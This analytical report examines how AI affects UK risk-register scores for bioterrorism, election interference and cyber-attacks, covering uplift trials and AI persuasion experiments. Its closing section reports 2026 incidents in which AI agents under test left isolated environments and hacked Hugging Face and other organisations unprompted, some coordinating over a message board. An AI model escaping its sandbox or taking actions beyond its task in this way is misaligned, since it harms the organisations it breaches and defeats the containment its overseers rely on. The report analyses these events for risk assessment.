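The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the people AI adds are less likely to try. He puts the share who would attempt it in a given year without AI at 0.3 in a million for the biologists and 0.03 in a million for the STEM graduates. He doubles the second figure when AI makes the work easier, but most of the newly capable people still come from groups with little inclination to try.

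These estimates of intent are based on very few cases, and the estimate of how much risk AI adds depends heavily on them. If the STEM graduates were as likely to try as the biologists, AI would add several times as much risk. Laboratory trials can't determine how likely either group is to try.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and supplied their own values. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. These figures are somewhat lower than Righetti's, but they rise by a similar factor. The uncertainty is very wide in both cases. Righetti's 90% range with the AI coaches runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. Over two years, that range would cover UK likelihood scores from 2 to 4, while his central estimates would move an entry from 2 to 3, as would those of the 2025 survey.

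The Hong trial is the closest thing so far to a test for the Lab Coach. It found no ten-point gain, even though its separate tasks were easier than making influenza from start to finish. But the top of its interval corresponds to a gain of just over ten points, so it can't completely rule one out. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached Righetti's threshold, but it provides little evidence about models released a year later.

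### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI could let more people do what experts can already do, or it could let experts make something worse than any known pathogen. Righetti's two coaches do only the first. In his estimates, they increase the chance of an epidemic but not its deadliness, which stays at a median of 2.5 million deaths.

He also considers a third ability, "Virus Discovery", in which AI helps identify pathogens that could cause an epidemic. Adding it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. Part of that increase could still come from wider access, because his definition includes spreading existing sensitive information as well as making new discoveries.

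Wider access mainly affects the likelihood score in a risk register, whereas a worse pathogen could exceed the worst case the register describes. An attack scenario that assumes a limited number of victims, for example, would not cover a pathogen that could spread around the world. The pandemic entry already has the highest impact score, so a deadlier disease could not raise that score.

The UK government gives one long-term example: *mirror biology*, the creation of organisms from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. It warns that AI and related technologies could lead to significant advances in this field, with dangerous consequences. Past outbreaks would offer little guidance on how to score such an event.

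AI developers make a similar distinction in their safety policies. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers help with novel weapons of much greater destructive potential. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It added in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

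These findings suggest that AI is widening access now and may raise the ceiling on capability later. They do not necessarily conflict with the Hong trial, because Anthropic was judging newer models and did not need a laboratory trial to reach its conclusion. Its thresholds also cover chemical weapons. A company uses such thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, and caution makes sense when the possible harm is so great. A risk owner needs to know how likely an attack is with those safeguards in place, which a threshold finding does not estimate.

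### The case for doubt and the replies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* is a leading statement of the sceptical view. It concludes that the studies and models of the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It recommends analysing the whole chain, from developing a harmful substance to deploying it, instead of inferring danger from one capability. The Hong trial later provided the best experimental support for this position, because models that did very well on biology tests did not help more beginners complete the core tasks.

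Sceptics also point out that a would-be terrorist could eventually find whatever a chatbot provides with an academic search engine. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* answers that capability is better understood as the amount of time and effort an attack takes than as something people simply have or lack. A cult in Oregon carried out a biological attack decades before language models existed, so AI was never necessary. But if it saves a group months of reading and failed experiments, more groups may decide that an attempt is worthwhile.

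AI could raise the risk by reducing the time, money and effort an attack takes, even if it makes nothing newly possible. The time that the AI group saved in growing cells is a small piece of evidence for this, but it doesn't establish how much the total falls. Someone who saves a month of reading but still needs a laboratory, materials and years of practice has reduced the total only slightly. To quantify the reduction, the sceptics' critics would need the same whole-chain analysis that the sceptics ask for.

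Another reply is that the evidence lags behind the technology. The experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists saw a growing gap between what evaluators can demonstrate about models and what the most advanced systems can do in practice. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, by which time companies had released better models. Sceptics can reasonably answer that this delay doesn't show that newer models are dangerous, and that earlier predictions of large uplift for novices were too high.

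The two sides have tested their claims mostly on beginners, but people with some training may be the ones for whom AI removes the last obstacle. Trained people can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and many already have access to a laboratory. A laboratory trial with such people, using current models and harmless material, would test both positions. If AI hardly helped them either, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. A large gain would be more worrying than the same gain among undergraduates, because Righetti's figures suggest that trained biologists are more likely to try.

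## How much does AI add to disinformation and election-interference scenarios?

AI makes political content cheaper to produce, and in experiments it persuades people in text conversations better than skilled humans do. There is much less evidence that it helps such content reach more voters or that it changes election results.

### What the UK entry covers

The government described threats to elections in several publications before the 2026 register included an entry on interference in the democratic process, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine lists five parts of that entry, and AI could affect all of them to some degree.

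| Part of the entry | What AI could do |
|---|---|
| Attacks on election infrastructure | help attackers find and exploit flaws in voter databases and other systems |
| Deterioration of the online information space | produce false or misleading content and hold persuasive conversations |
| Harassment and intimidation of candidates or voters | produce fake images and threatening messages in bulk |
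| Hacking and leaking of sensitive information | help attackers break in, search what they steal and forge additions to it |
| Foreign involvement in any of these | let foreigners write fluently in the voters' language and run more accounts |

Election hacking and harassment of candidates did not begin with AI. Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026) recounts that Russian military intelligence breached Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and compromised election systems in Illinois in 2016. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that attackers have tried to breach voter registration databases in all 50 US states and succeeded in at least 20 over the last decade. The UK's Electoral Commission (2025), which oversees elections, found that 61% of candidates who answered its survey after the May 2025 elections had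 experienced harassment or security threats. Candidates with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but the baseline is clearly high.

The official response doesn't depend much on AI either. The UK government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* tells returning officers, who run elections locally, to contact the Electoral Commission and a police specialist about both deepfakes of candidates (realistic AI-generated imitations) and other false information. By the register's usual reasoning, AI-generated falsehoods therefore don't need a separate entry.

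Deciding what event to score is much harder. The Cabinet Office did not give scores for the entry when announcing it, and any score depends heavily on which stage of an interference campaign counts as the harm in the scenario. If the event is a misleading AI-generated video of a politician circulating before a vote, that already happens, so the likelihood would be near the top of the scale and AI could hardly raise it. If the event is interference changing the result, the likelihood is much lower, and nobody may ever know whether it happened.

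The current two-year window for malicious risks may include only smaller elections, because the next UK general election is not due until 2029, although it could come sooner. A later edition could give a higher chance of interference in a general election simply because the vote is closer, even if AI has not changed.

Some of the harm also happens too gradually to be tied to a specific date. The UK Government's 2026 guide describes disinformation as one of the ways other states try to erode public trust and divide communities. Such efforts can continue for years, including between elections.

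### Producing the content

An influence campaign has to produce content, get it to people, change their minds and thereby affect an outcome. Suppose a campaign messages a million voters and 1% of them have a conversation with its AI system. If 3% of those people change their vote, and half of the changes last until polling day, the campaign changes 150 votes. A system twice as persuasive would change 300. But if the campaign kept the original system and got 10% of the voters to talk to it, it would change 1,500. These figures are invented, but they show why making a system much more persuasive can matter less than getting many more people to talk to it.

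Most of the evidence concerns production and persuasion, probably because these are easier to study. Researchers can study production by looking at content, and persuasion by running experiments. They usually need data from the platforms to measure reach, and they need to know how people would otherwise have voted to measure the effect on an election result.

AI clearly makes disinformation easier to produce. A June 2026 report on the US midterm elections by the cybersecurity firm Check Point found that AI lowers costs, speeds up content creation, makes impersonation more convincing and lets influence campaigns grow faster, according to MeriTalk's *Hackers Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections, Report Says* (2026). Check Point sells security services, so it has some interest in describing a growing threat, but few people would dispute these points.

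The examples are less alarming than the general description. In one, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, a national party body, made an advertisement that used AI to show James Talarico, a Texas Senate candidate, reciting his own past social media posts. A count of AI-generated political content would include this advertisement, though it has little to do with foreign interference.

Cheaper content also adds little if campaigns already had plenty. Salon describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to flood social media with false and divisive posts in 2016. A similar organisation could now use AI to cut its wage bill, but it would still need people to read the posts. However, a paid worker can hold only a few conversations at a time, so if conversations persuade people better than posts do, AI could remove a limit on what such organisations can achieve.

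### The large persuasion study of 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that conversations are more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

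Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by AI. Conversations with the same models changed opinions 41% more than the message did in one test and 52% more in another. These results suggest that the same AI could change opinions more in conversation than through the large numbers of posts that disinformation scenarios often assume, provided people are willing to talk to it.

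Much of the worry about AI and elections concerns messages tailored to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of giving AI models information about the person they were talking to, including age, gender and party. On average, this added less than half a point to the shift in people's opinions. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped much more. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

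The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, a small open-source model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. A state or campaign could therefore run a persuasive system on its own computers, where an AI company's safeguards would not apply.

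Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because another model that was told to make information up made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

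An assessor also needs a human baseline, because interference campaigns could always hire people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with AI about something non-political.

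The human persuaders were very well prepared. The researchers chose one group of ordinary people through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

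| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and its other leads from the first three combined. AI was ahead on all ten issues, and no individual human did reliably better. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans.

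AI's advantage apparently came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Text messages and social media replies are usually short, so in campaigns that use them, AI might persuade only about as well as an excellent human debater, though at much lower cost.

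AI adds about 6 points per conversation for a campaign that would otherwise have hired canvassers like those in the study, and nearly 13 for one that couldn't have afforded any. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, a typical 14-minute conversation would cost about £33 in wages, so many campaigns could not afford very many. The saving may matter less to a well-funded state.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. The 2,888 participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with an AI that tried to persuade them, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something else. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the persuasive AI increased it by 21.3 pence,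 more than three times as much. This shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think, but giving away part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed earlier participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments answered. Five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of decline, but they suggest that a conversation shortly before polling day would matter far more than one the previous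 year.

All this evidence comes from paid volunteers who talked with strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not volunteer may react differently, and that friends or experienced politicians may persuade people in ways their human participants could not. The three opinion experiments measured views on policies, which are probably easier to shift than support for a party or candidate.

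### The argument about reach and attention

The experiments start with people who have already agreed to talk, but a real campaign must first get people to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in 2025, because many people have little interest in politics and many other demands on their attention. The 2026 paper adds that content usually varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. If so, an analyst can infer little about AI's effect on an electorate just from knowing that it is a better persuader.

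On this view, the limit on disinformation is demand. People who follow a conspiracy theorist already have more false claims available than they can read, and people who avoid politics won't read new ones. AI could therefore increase the supply enormously with little effect. Platforms can also require users to verify who they are, which makes it hard for automated accounts to reach anyone.

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that promotes democracy, has studied *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, in which people run networks of fake accounts made to look independent. It regards these networks as a persistent threat but warns against overestimating them, because they are limited in number. This gives some support to the sceptics' view of the effect of fake accounts so far, but it does not show what such networks could do if each account could hold a good conversation.

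The main reply is that AI may not need attention-getting posts to reach people, because they already use chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and that some of these conversations are about politics. Social media users also ask AI to settle public arguments. An operator who could influence a popular chatbot's answers would have the reach that a fake account lacks.

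Chatbots can mislead voters even when nobody is trying to influence an election. Democracy Reporting International tested chatbots and found alarming errors in their answers about elections, with much higher error rates in languages other than English. A voter who goes to the wrong polling station on a chatbot's advice suffers much the same harm as one deceived by a hostile state. It's unclear whether the new entry would cover such errors, because they involve no deliberate interference.

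AI also lets campaigns start conversations with voters. US political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations. Campaigns can therefore hold more conversations than they could staff, though they still depend on people replying. A very cheap operation can tolerate a low reply rate.

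Groups of AI agents working together might have a larger effect. Many accounts that appeared to agree could make a view look popular, and real people might then pay attention to it or spread it themselves. This would directly answer the sceptics, because it would increase the reach of disinformation as well as the supply. The persuasion experiments paired one AI system with one person, so they did not measure this effect. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, but that alone does not show that the accounts are coordinated or that anyone believes them.

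Some findings from the experiments bear on reach. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fixed payment, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people find these conversations interesting once they start, though it is only modest evidence about the general public, since everyone in the study had signed up for a survey. But AI's effect declined over several months, so a campaign may have to speak to the same voters repeatedly, which requires even more of their attention.

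The victory over world-champion debaters is striking, but it has little bearing on the sceptics' argument, because persuasive skill has no effect on someone who deletes a political text message unread. A better test would be to send AI-written invitations to a random sample of voters, count how many choose to talk, and compare their later opinions with those of similar voters who received no invitation.

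### Evidence from real elections

Monitoring can show whether people use AI in campaigns, but it rarely shows what effect that use has. The Canadian count of AI-generated disinformation campaigns, mentioned earlier, suggests that AI use was already fairly common by 2024, but it does not show how many voters saw the material. A video with ten million views and one with fifty would each count as an example of AI use, though only the first could plausibly affect a national vote.

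The last step, from changed minds to a changed outcome, was uncertain long before AI. Russia's interference in 2016 included online disinformation and the theft of campaign material, and years of investigation followed. There is no evidence that it altered votes, but according to a Salon commentary by a scholar of election security, it lowered trust in elections and widened political divisions. If the harm is a loss of trust, interference can succeed without changing who wins, and an assessor who looked only for changed results would miss it.

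Both sides in an election can also use AI. If two parties persuade equal numbers of each other's supporters, the result stays the same even if thousands of people change their votes. Unequal access is more likely to cause a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns or states might get the best systems first, and that AI developers could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

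Future evidence from the United States may be harder to interpret, because the government has cut back the bodies that looked for interference. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that the FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception operations and shared information with state officials and social media companies. The Trump administration has also cut staff who worked on foreign disinformation at the national cybersecurity agency. Salon reports that in 2025 the administration withdrew funding from a centre that election officials used to share information about threats.

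If American officials report fewer AI-enabled campaigns after these cuts, the reason may be that there are fewer campaigns or that fewer people are looking for them. A UK risk owner who relies on allied monitoring would need to know which before lowering a risk score.

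## Do likelihood and impact scores show what AI adds?

AI can make an emergency several times as likely without changing its score in the UK register, because each score covers a wide range of probabilities. Officials also score entries one at a time, which hides the effect of a capability that raises many risks at once. The published score for cyber-attacks on infrastructure was the same in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but we can infer very little from that about how much AI added in those years.

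### Increases that fit inside one band

A likelihood score of 4 covers chances from 5% to 25%. If AI raised the chance of the water-company attack from 5.5% to 22%, the attack would be four times as likely but would still score 4. If the chance had started at 24%, a rise of two percentage points would have raised the score to 5. The chances used here and in the worked examples below are illustrations, not estimates for any real entry.

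The top likelihood band runs from 25% to 100%, so an event whose likelihood rises from 30% to 90% still scores 5. On the yardstick UK intelligence analysts use, the same event would move from "unlikely" to "highly likely".

The bottom band may be the widest. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes an earlier version of the method, in which a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included. (Officials could also include an attack if they had credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability.) Over five years, that minimum comes to about 0.005%. An accident with that likelihood could become 40 times as likely and still score 1. The accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory scores 1 for likelihood, so even a large effect of AI on laboratory accidents might not change the score.

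Whether an increase in likelihood changes an entry's score depends on where the entry starts within its band. Suppose entries are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many have a likelihood between 1% and 2% as between 2% and 4%. If AI multiplies every likelihood by *k*, the share of entries in the three middle bands that move up a band is log *k* ÷ log 5, for any *k* from 1 to 5.

| AI multiplies the likelihood by | Share of entries that move up a band |
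|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 100% |

If the risk of an outbreak roughly doubled, as the forecasters expected after a fivefold rise in novices' laboratory success, its score would therefore stay the same more often than not. Righetti's sevenfold increase would always change the score. Small increases can also build up without changing it. After the five successive 20% rises in the earlier example, 43% of entries would still have their original score. Owners' estimates may cluster at round numbers such as 10%, which would change these shares.

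Officials may know more than the score shows, because departments estimate a percentage before converting it to a score. For malicious risks, though, that percentage comes from the intelligence yardstick, on which "highly unlikely" means 5–25%, the same range as a score of 4. If analysts supply only the phrase, there may be no more precise estimate that AI could change.

Impact scores cover equally broad ranges. If AI-assisted malware prolongs an outage so that it kills 150 people instead of 50, the score for deaths stays the same. The top score covers any toll above 1,000 deaths, including one as high as the UK's from Covid-19, which was more than 200,000 according to The Record.

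Wide bands can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one attack has a 5.5% chance and would cost £110 million, and another has a 4.5% chance and would cost £900 million. Both have an impact score of 3, but the first has a higher likelihood score, so it ranks higher on the matrix. Its expected cost is about £6 million, compared with about £40 million for the second.

Using a change in score to measure AI's effect has the same problem. If AI had raised the chance of the cheaper attack from 4.9% to 5.5%, the score would have gone up, but the expected cost would have risen by less than £1 million. If AI had tripled the chance of the costlier attack from 1.5% to 4.5%, the expected cost would have risen by £27 million, but the score would have stayed at 3.

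According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the scales are uneven so that very large differences in likelihood and impact fit on one matrix. Five broad bands are enough to show that a pandemic deserves more attention than a rail accident, but they are much less useful for tracking one risk from year to year, which is necessary for finding AI's effect.

### Several events at once

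Emergency planners also need to know the chance that at least one of many events will happen, which can rise a lot even when the chance of each changes only modestly. Ten independent entries with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance of at least one event. If AI triples each chance to 6%, the combined chance rises to 46%. Every entry's likelihood score would then move from 3 to 4, so someone comparing editions would notice. But if each chance rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, the combined chance rises from 14% to 37% and all ten scores stay at 3.

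These figures assume that the events are independent, which is as doubtful for separate entries as for repeated attempts at one attack. If a company released a powerful model that anyone could download, or a criminal group started selling an easy-to-use hacking tool, attackers of water companies, hospitals and data centres would all become more capable at the same time.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a tool spreads during the two-year window. Each of ten attacks has a 22% chance of succeeding if it does, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Overall, each attack then has a 6% chance of succeeding, as in the independent case.

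| Ten entries | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 0.2 | 18% | 0.09% |
| 6% each, independent | 0.6 | 46% | 1.9% |
| 6% each, with a shared cause | 0.6 | 33% | 7.7% |

Compared with independent attacks, the shared cause makes it more likely that no attack happens, because the tool usually doesn't spread. It also makes three or more attacks four times as likely, because the tool helps every attacker when it does spread. An official who scored "three or more of these attacks within two years" as a single event would give it a likelihood score of 1 in the first row and 4 in the last, while each of the ten separate entries would move up by only one point.

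Several events can do much more harm if they happen together than if they are spread over ten years. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government warns that the standard response to a water outage may be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers lose supply or the outage lasts for weeks. A country with enough tankers to respond to an attack on one water company might not have enough for attacks on three. The government also advises organisations to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened at the same time.

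The register already allows for some combinations. Its entry on a national power outage covers a "domino effect" in which water, communications and transport also fail. Because the first failure causes the rest, assessors can count all the damage as the impact of one event. But when a widely available AI tool helps unrelated attackers, no attack causes another, and each entry's impact covers only its own damage.

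The new entry on digital resilience failure, which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, comes closer to describing several failures with a shared cause. Infosecurity Magazine lists communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems among those that could shut down together. Officials can therefore score simultaneous failures as one event when they have a recent example to work from. This does not settle whether they should write a similar joint scenario for AI-enabled attacks.

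### The scores in three editions

The table below compares positions on the published matrices for 2023, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) and the 2026 guide. Each pair lists the likelihood score first, then the impact score.

| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks on infrastructure (group average) | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Conventional attacks on infrastructure (group average) | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
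| Larger-scale CBRN attacks (group average) | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 1 or 2, 5 |
| Medium-scale CBRN attacks (group average) | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks (group average) | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Laboratory release of a pathogen | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Pandemic | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Cyber-attacks on water, data infrastructure and police (three entries, same scores) | – | – | 4, 3 |
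| Digital resilience failure | – | – | 4, 4 |

The 2026 guide numbers the CBRN and laboratory entries but doesn't name them all, so those rows assume that the entries kept their 2025 order. The likelihood score for the larger-scale CBRN group is also inferred. The group is in a lower column than the national power outage, which is in a lower column than the pandemic at 4, so its score can be no higher than 2. Entry numbers can change between editions, so comparisons require care. The larger-scale group was number 9 in 2023 and number 7 in 2025.

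No existing entry in the table received a higher likelihood score between 2023 and 2026. The likelihood of two CBRN groups apparently fell in 2026, although the government's biological security report, published the same day, described AI as giving hostile actors new opportunities. The two documents don't necessarily conflict, because each group's position is an average. Better evidence about a nuclear attack could lower the average even while AI made a biological attack more likely. Moving a scenario between groups could also change both averages, even if the scenario itself stayed the same. The government says further evidence has strengthened some of its assessments of state and terrorist threats, but it doesn't explain these particular changes.

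Averaging also makes the cyber score slow to change. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reports that the 2023 matrix combined all the cyber-attack risks into one position. Suppose such a group has seven scenarios, all with a likelihood of 4, and officials round the average to the nearest whole number. The group's position would change only if at least four of the seven rose to 5.

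If the three new cyber entries belong to this group, they could not have changed its average score, because their scores match it. But with a 10% chance for each attack, the chance of at least one rises from 52% for seven independent scenarios to 65% for ten. That increase doesn't measure AI's effect either, since attackers could have targeted water companies and police systems before the government listed them.

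### What an unchanged score can mean

Defence Online (2026) reports that the latest update reflects how AI is accelerating the sophistication and spread of cyber-attacks. But the cyber group has the same position as in 2023, when the scores came from an assessment that officials had finished before ChatGPT was released. There are several possible explanations for this.

The likelihood may have risen within its band. An entry that stays at 4 could be anywhere from a fifth as likely as before to five times as likely, so an unchanged score rules out only changes greater than fivefold. If the score is a group average, individual scenarios could have changed by even more than that.

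Better defences may also have cancelled out AI's effect. If AI doubled attackers' chance of success and better patching halved it, the score should stay the same, because a planner needs to know the remaining risk. But the country would then depend much more on the better patching, and a reader couldn't tell this from the score. A cut to the maintenance budget could double the risk even if AI did not improve further.

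Alternatively, the score may now apply to a worse event. Officials rewrote the health care and transport cyber scenarios for the 2025 edition but listed no new cyber scores. Suppose an old scenario, in which one hospital group went offline for a week, had an 8% chance. Officials replace it with one in which several groups lose their systems for a month. The new event would have a 3% chance without AI, but AI raises it to 8%. The likelihood score stays at 4, even though AI has more than doubled the chance of the new event.

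Another possibility is that the owner may never have estimated AI's effect. The requirement to give evidence on chronic risks at every update makes this less likely than it was, but the public can't see the evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an owner studied AI carefully and found little effect or just left last year's score in place.

Local registers can have the same problem. London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) marks a cyber-attack on electricity infrastructure and a biological attack in an open urban area as "static". It also records that the cyber-attack entry, now R21b, was R21 in 2024. If R21 also covered physical attacks, there is no earlier score for cyber-attacks alone to compare with the 2025 score.

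Changed scores can be almost as hard to interpret. Professional Security's *what experts say about risks* questions why the likelihood of a conventional attack on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3 in 2025, when Scandinavian countries were experiencing attacks on energy and communication links in the Baltic. The government's list of changes notes only that the score is an average of several scenarios. The 2023 edition had an entry for a malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure, which is missing from the 2025 contents page. If that entry was one of the averaged scenarios, removing it could have lowered the score even if no other attack had become less likely.

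The individual entries show uncertainty lines around each plotted point, which the matrix leaves out. These lines reflect the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside factors such as global events. For the digital outage, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, one band either side of the entry's position on the matrix. An owner who was unsure how much AI would help attackers could lengthen the line without moving the point.

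Businesses that use the register to set priorities might take a steady score to mean a steady threat, though this may not happen often. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the business continuity professional body BCI, reports that only just over 40% of organisations use national or industry registers to look for new risks. BCI's research also found that practitioners already rank cyber security and AI among their greatest concerns for the next five to ten years.

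### Planning around one worst case

A score applies only to the version of an event that officials chose to describe. Before 2023, the register's worst-case pandemic was an influenza-like illness. Officials reasoned that any new airborne pathogen would share important features with flu, so a plan for pandemic flu would overlap considerably with a plan for other such diseases. Even an accurate likelihood score for a flu pandemic could not show which parts of the plan would fail against a different disease, such as Covid-19.

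The same could happen with AI and the water scenario, which describes a long outage at one company. AI helps attackers try more targets but helps them less with control equipment, so it might do more to increase short disruptions at twenty companies than a long outage at one. The scenario's score would then hardly change, even if the total harm from attacks on water companies grew.

The UK government has changed its method since the pandemic, following a review for the 2023 edition that it describes as the most substantial since the assessment began. The review drew on external challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering and on a House of Lords inquiry into risk planning. The main changes the government lists are that it removed chronic risks, extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, and added or updated measures of impact. One new measure covers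 the government's own ability to deliver services, which would capture some of the harm from an AI-assisted attack on a benefits system. None of the three changes makes small increases in likelihood easier to see.

The official Covid-19 Inquiry later made recommendations on how the government assesses risks. By the time of the 2025 register, the government had published its response and replaced the flu-based worst case with a generic pandemic. It also said it was reshaping worst cases to include "multiple and varied scenarios" when assessing impacts.

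A generic scenario is better for planning, but it makes AI's contribution harder to see. Suppose natural pandemics have a 10% chance over five years. The experts surveyed in 2025 put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% with a sufficiently capable AI. If each of those epidemics counted as a pandemic, the total chance over five years would rise from about 11% to 17%. The human-caused part would be roughly five times as large, but the pandemic's likelihood would still score 4. Separate scenarios for natural and human-caused outbreaks would show the change but would mean more work for the owner.

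The government's best defence of broad scores is that it uses them to plan for consequences that many risks share, with general capabilities such as national stockpiles and expert response teams. A hospital that has lost its water supply needs bottled water whether the chance of an attack was 6% or 20%, so an increase in likelihood within a single band doesn't change what kind of help the government should prepare.

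How much help the government should prepare depends on how often emergencies happen and how close together they are. A stockpile that takes a year to refill may be adequate for one emergency every ten years but too small for one every two, and a response team can't attend three emergencies at once. AI could change both the frequency and the spacing of emergencies without changing any individual score. The more frequent updates that the UK government (2026) describes in its progress report on resilience will bring in new evidence about AI sooner, but officials will still convert each new estimate to the same five-point scale.

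## Which AI risks fit no existing scenario?

Broad scores can hide AI's effect on events already on the register, and events missing from the register have no score that could reflect it.

### A test for AI-specific risks

An *AI-specific risk* is one that no existing scenario describes because its cause, course or remedy depends on AI. To identify one, an assessor can try to adapt the closest entry on the risk register. If changing the likelihood and impact figures is enough, AI is an amplifier. If the assessor has to rewrite the cause, the warning signs or the response, the risk is AI-specific.

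A hacker's use of AI to shut down a water company's pumps is a clear case of amplification, because the motive, the warning signs and the response are the same as in an attack without AI.

Whether an AI risk fits an existing scenario depends on how detailed the scenario's entry is. An entry for "a serious computer problem" would cover almost any AI event, while one that named a particular piece of malware would cover almost none. A sensible rule is to count a rewrite of the entry only if it would change what somebody does, such as whom they monitor or call. The government applies a similar rule when it decides whether to add a scenario. Responding to an event also involves both helping the people affected and stopping whatever is harming them, and AI may change one without the other.

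### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) broke into several organisations' systems without a human attacker directing them.

| Victim | What the developer had asked the AI to do | What the AI reached | Who first discovered the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | solve a test of hacking skill | servers, credentials and four private code repositories | Hugging Face, within days |
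| Three organisations that Anthropic did not name | find hidden information in simulated hacking exercises | credentials and several hundred rows of real data, among other things | Anthropic, up to three months later |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | research public spending on medicine | non-public files, but apparently no patient records | OpenAI, within eight weeks |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports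 that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and that Meta's models have also hacked real systems during testing.

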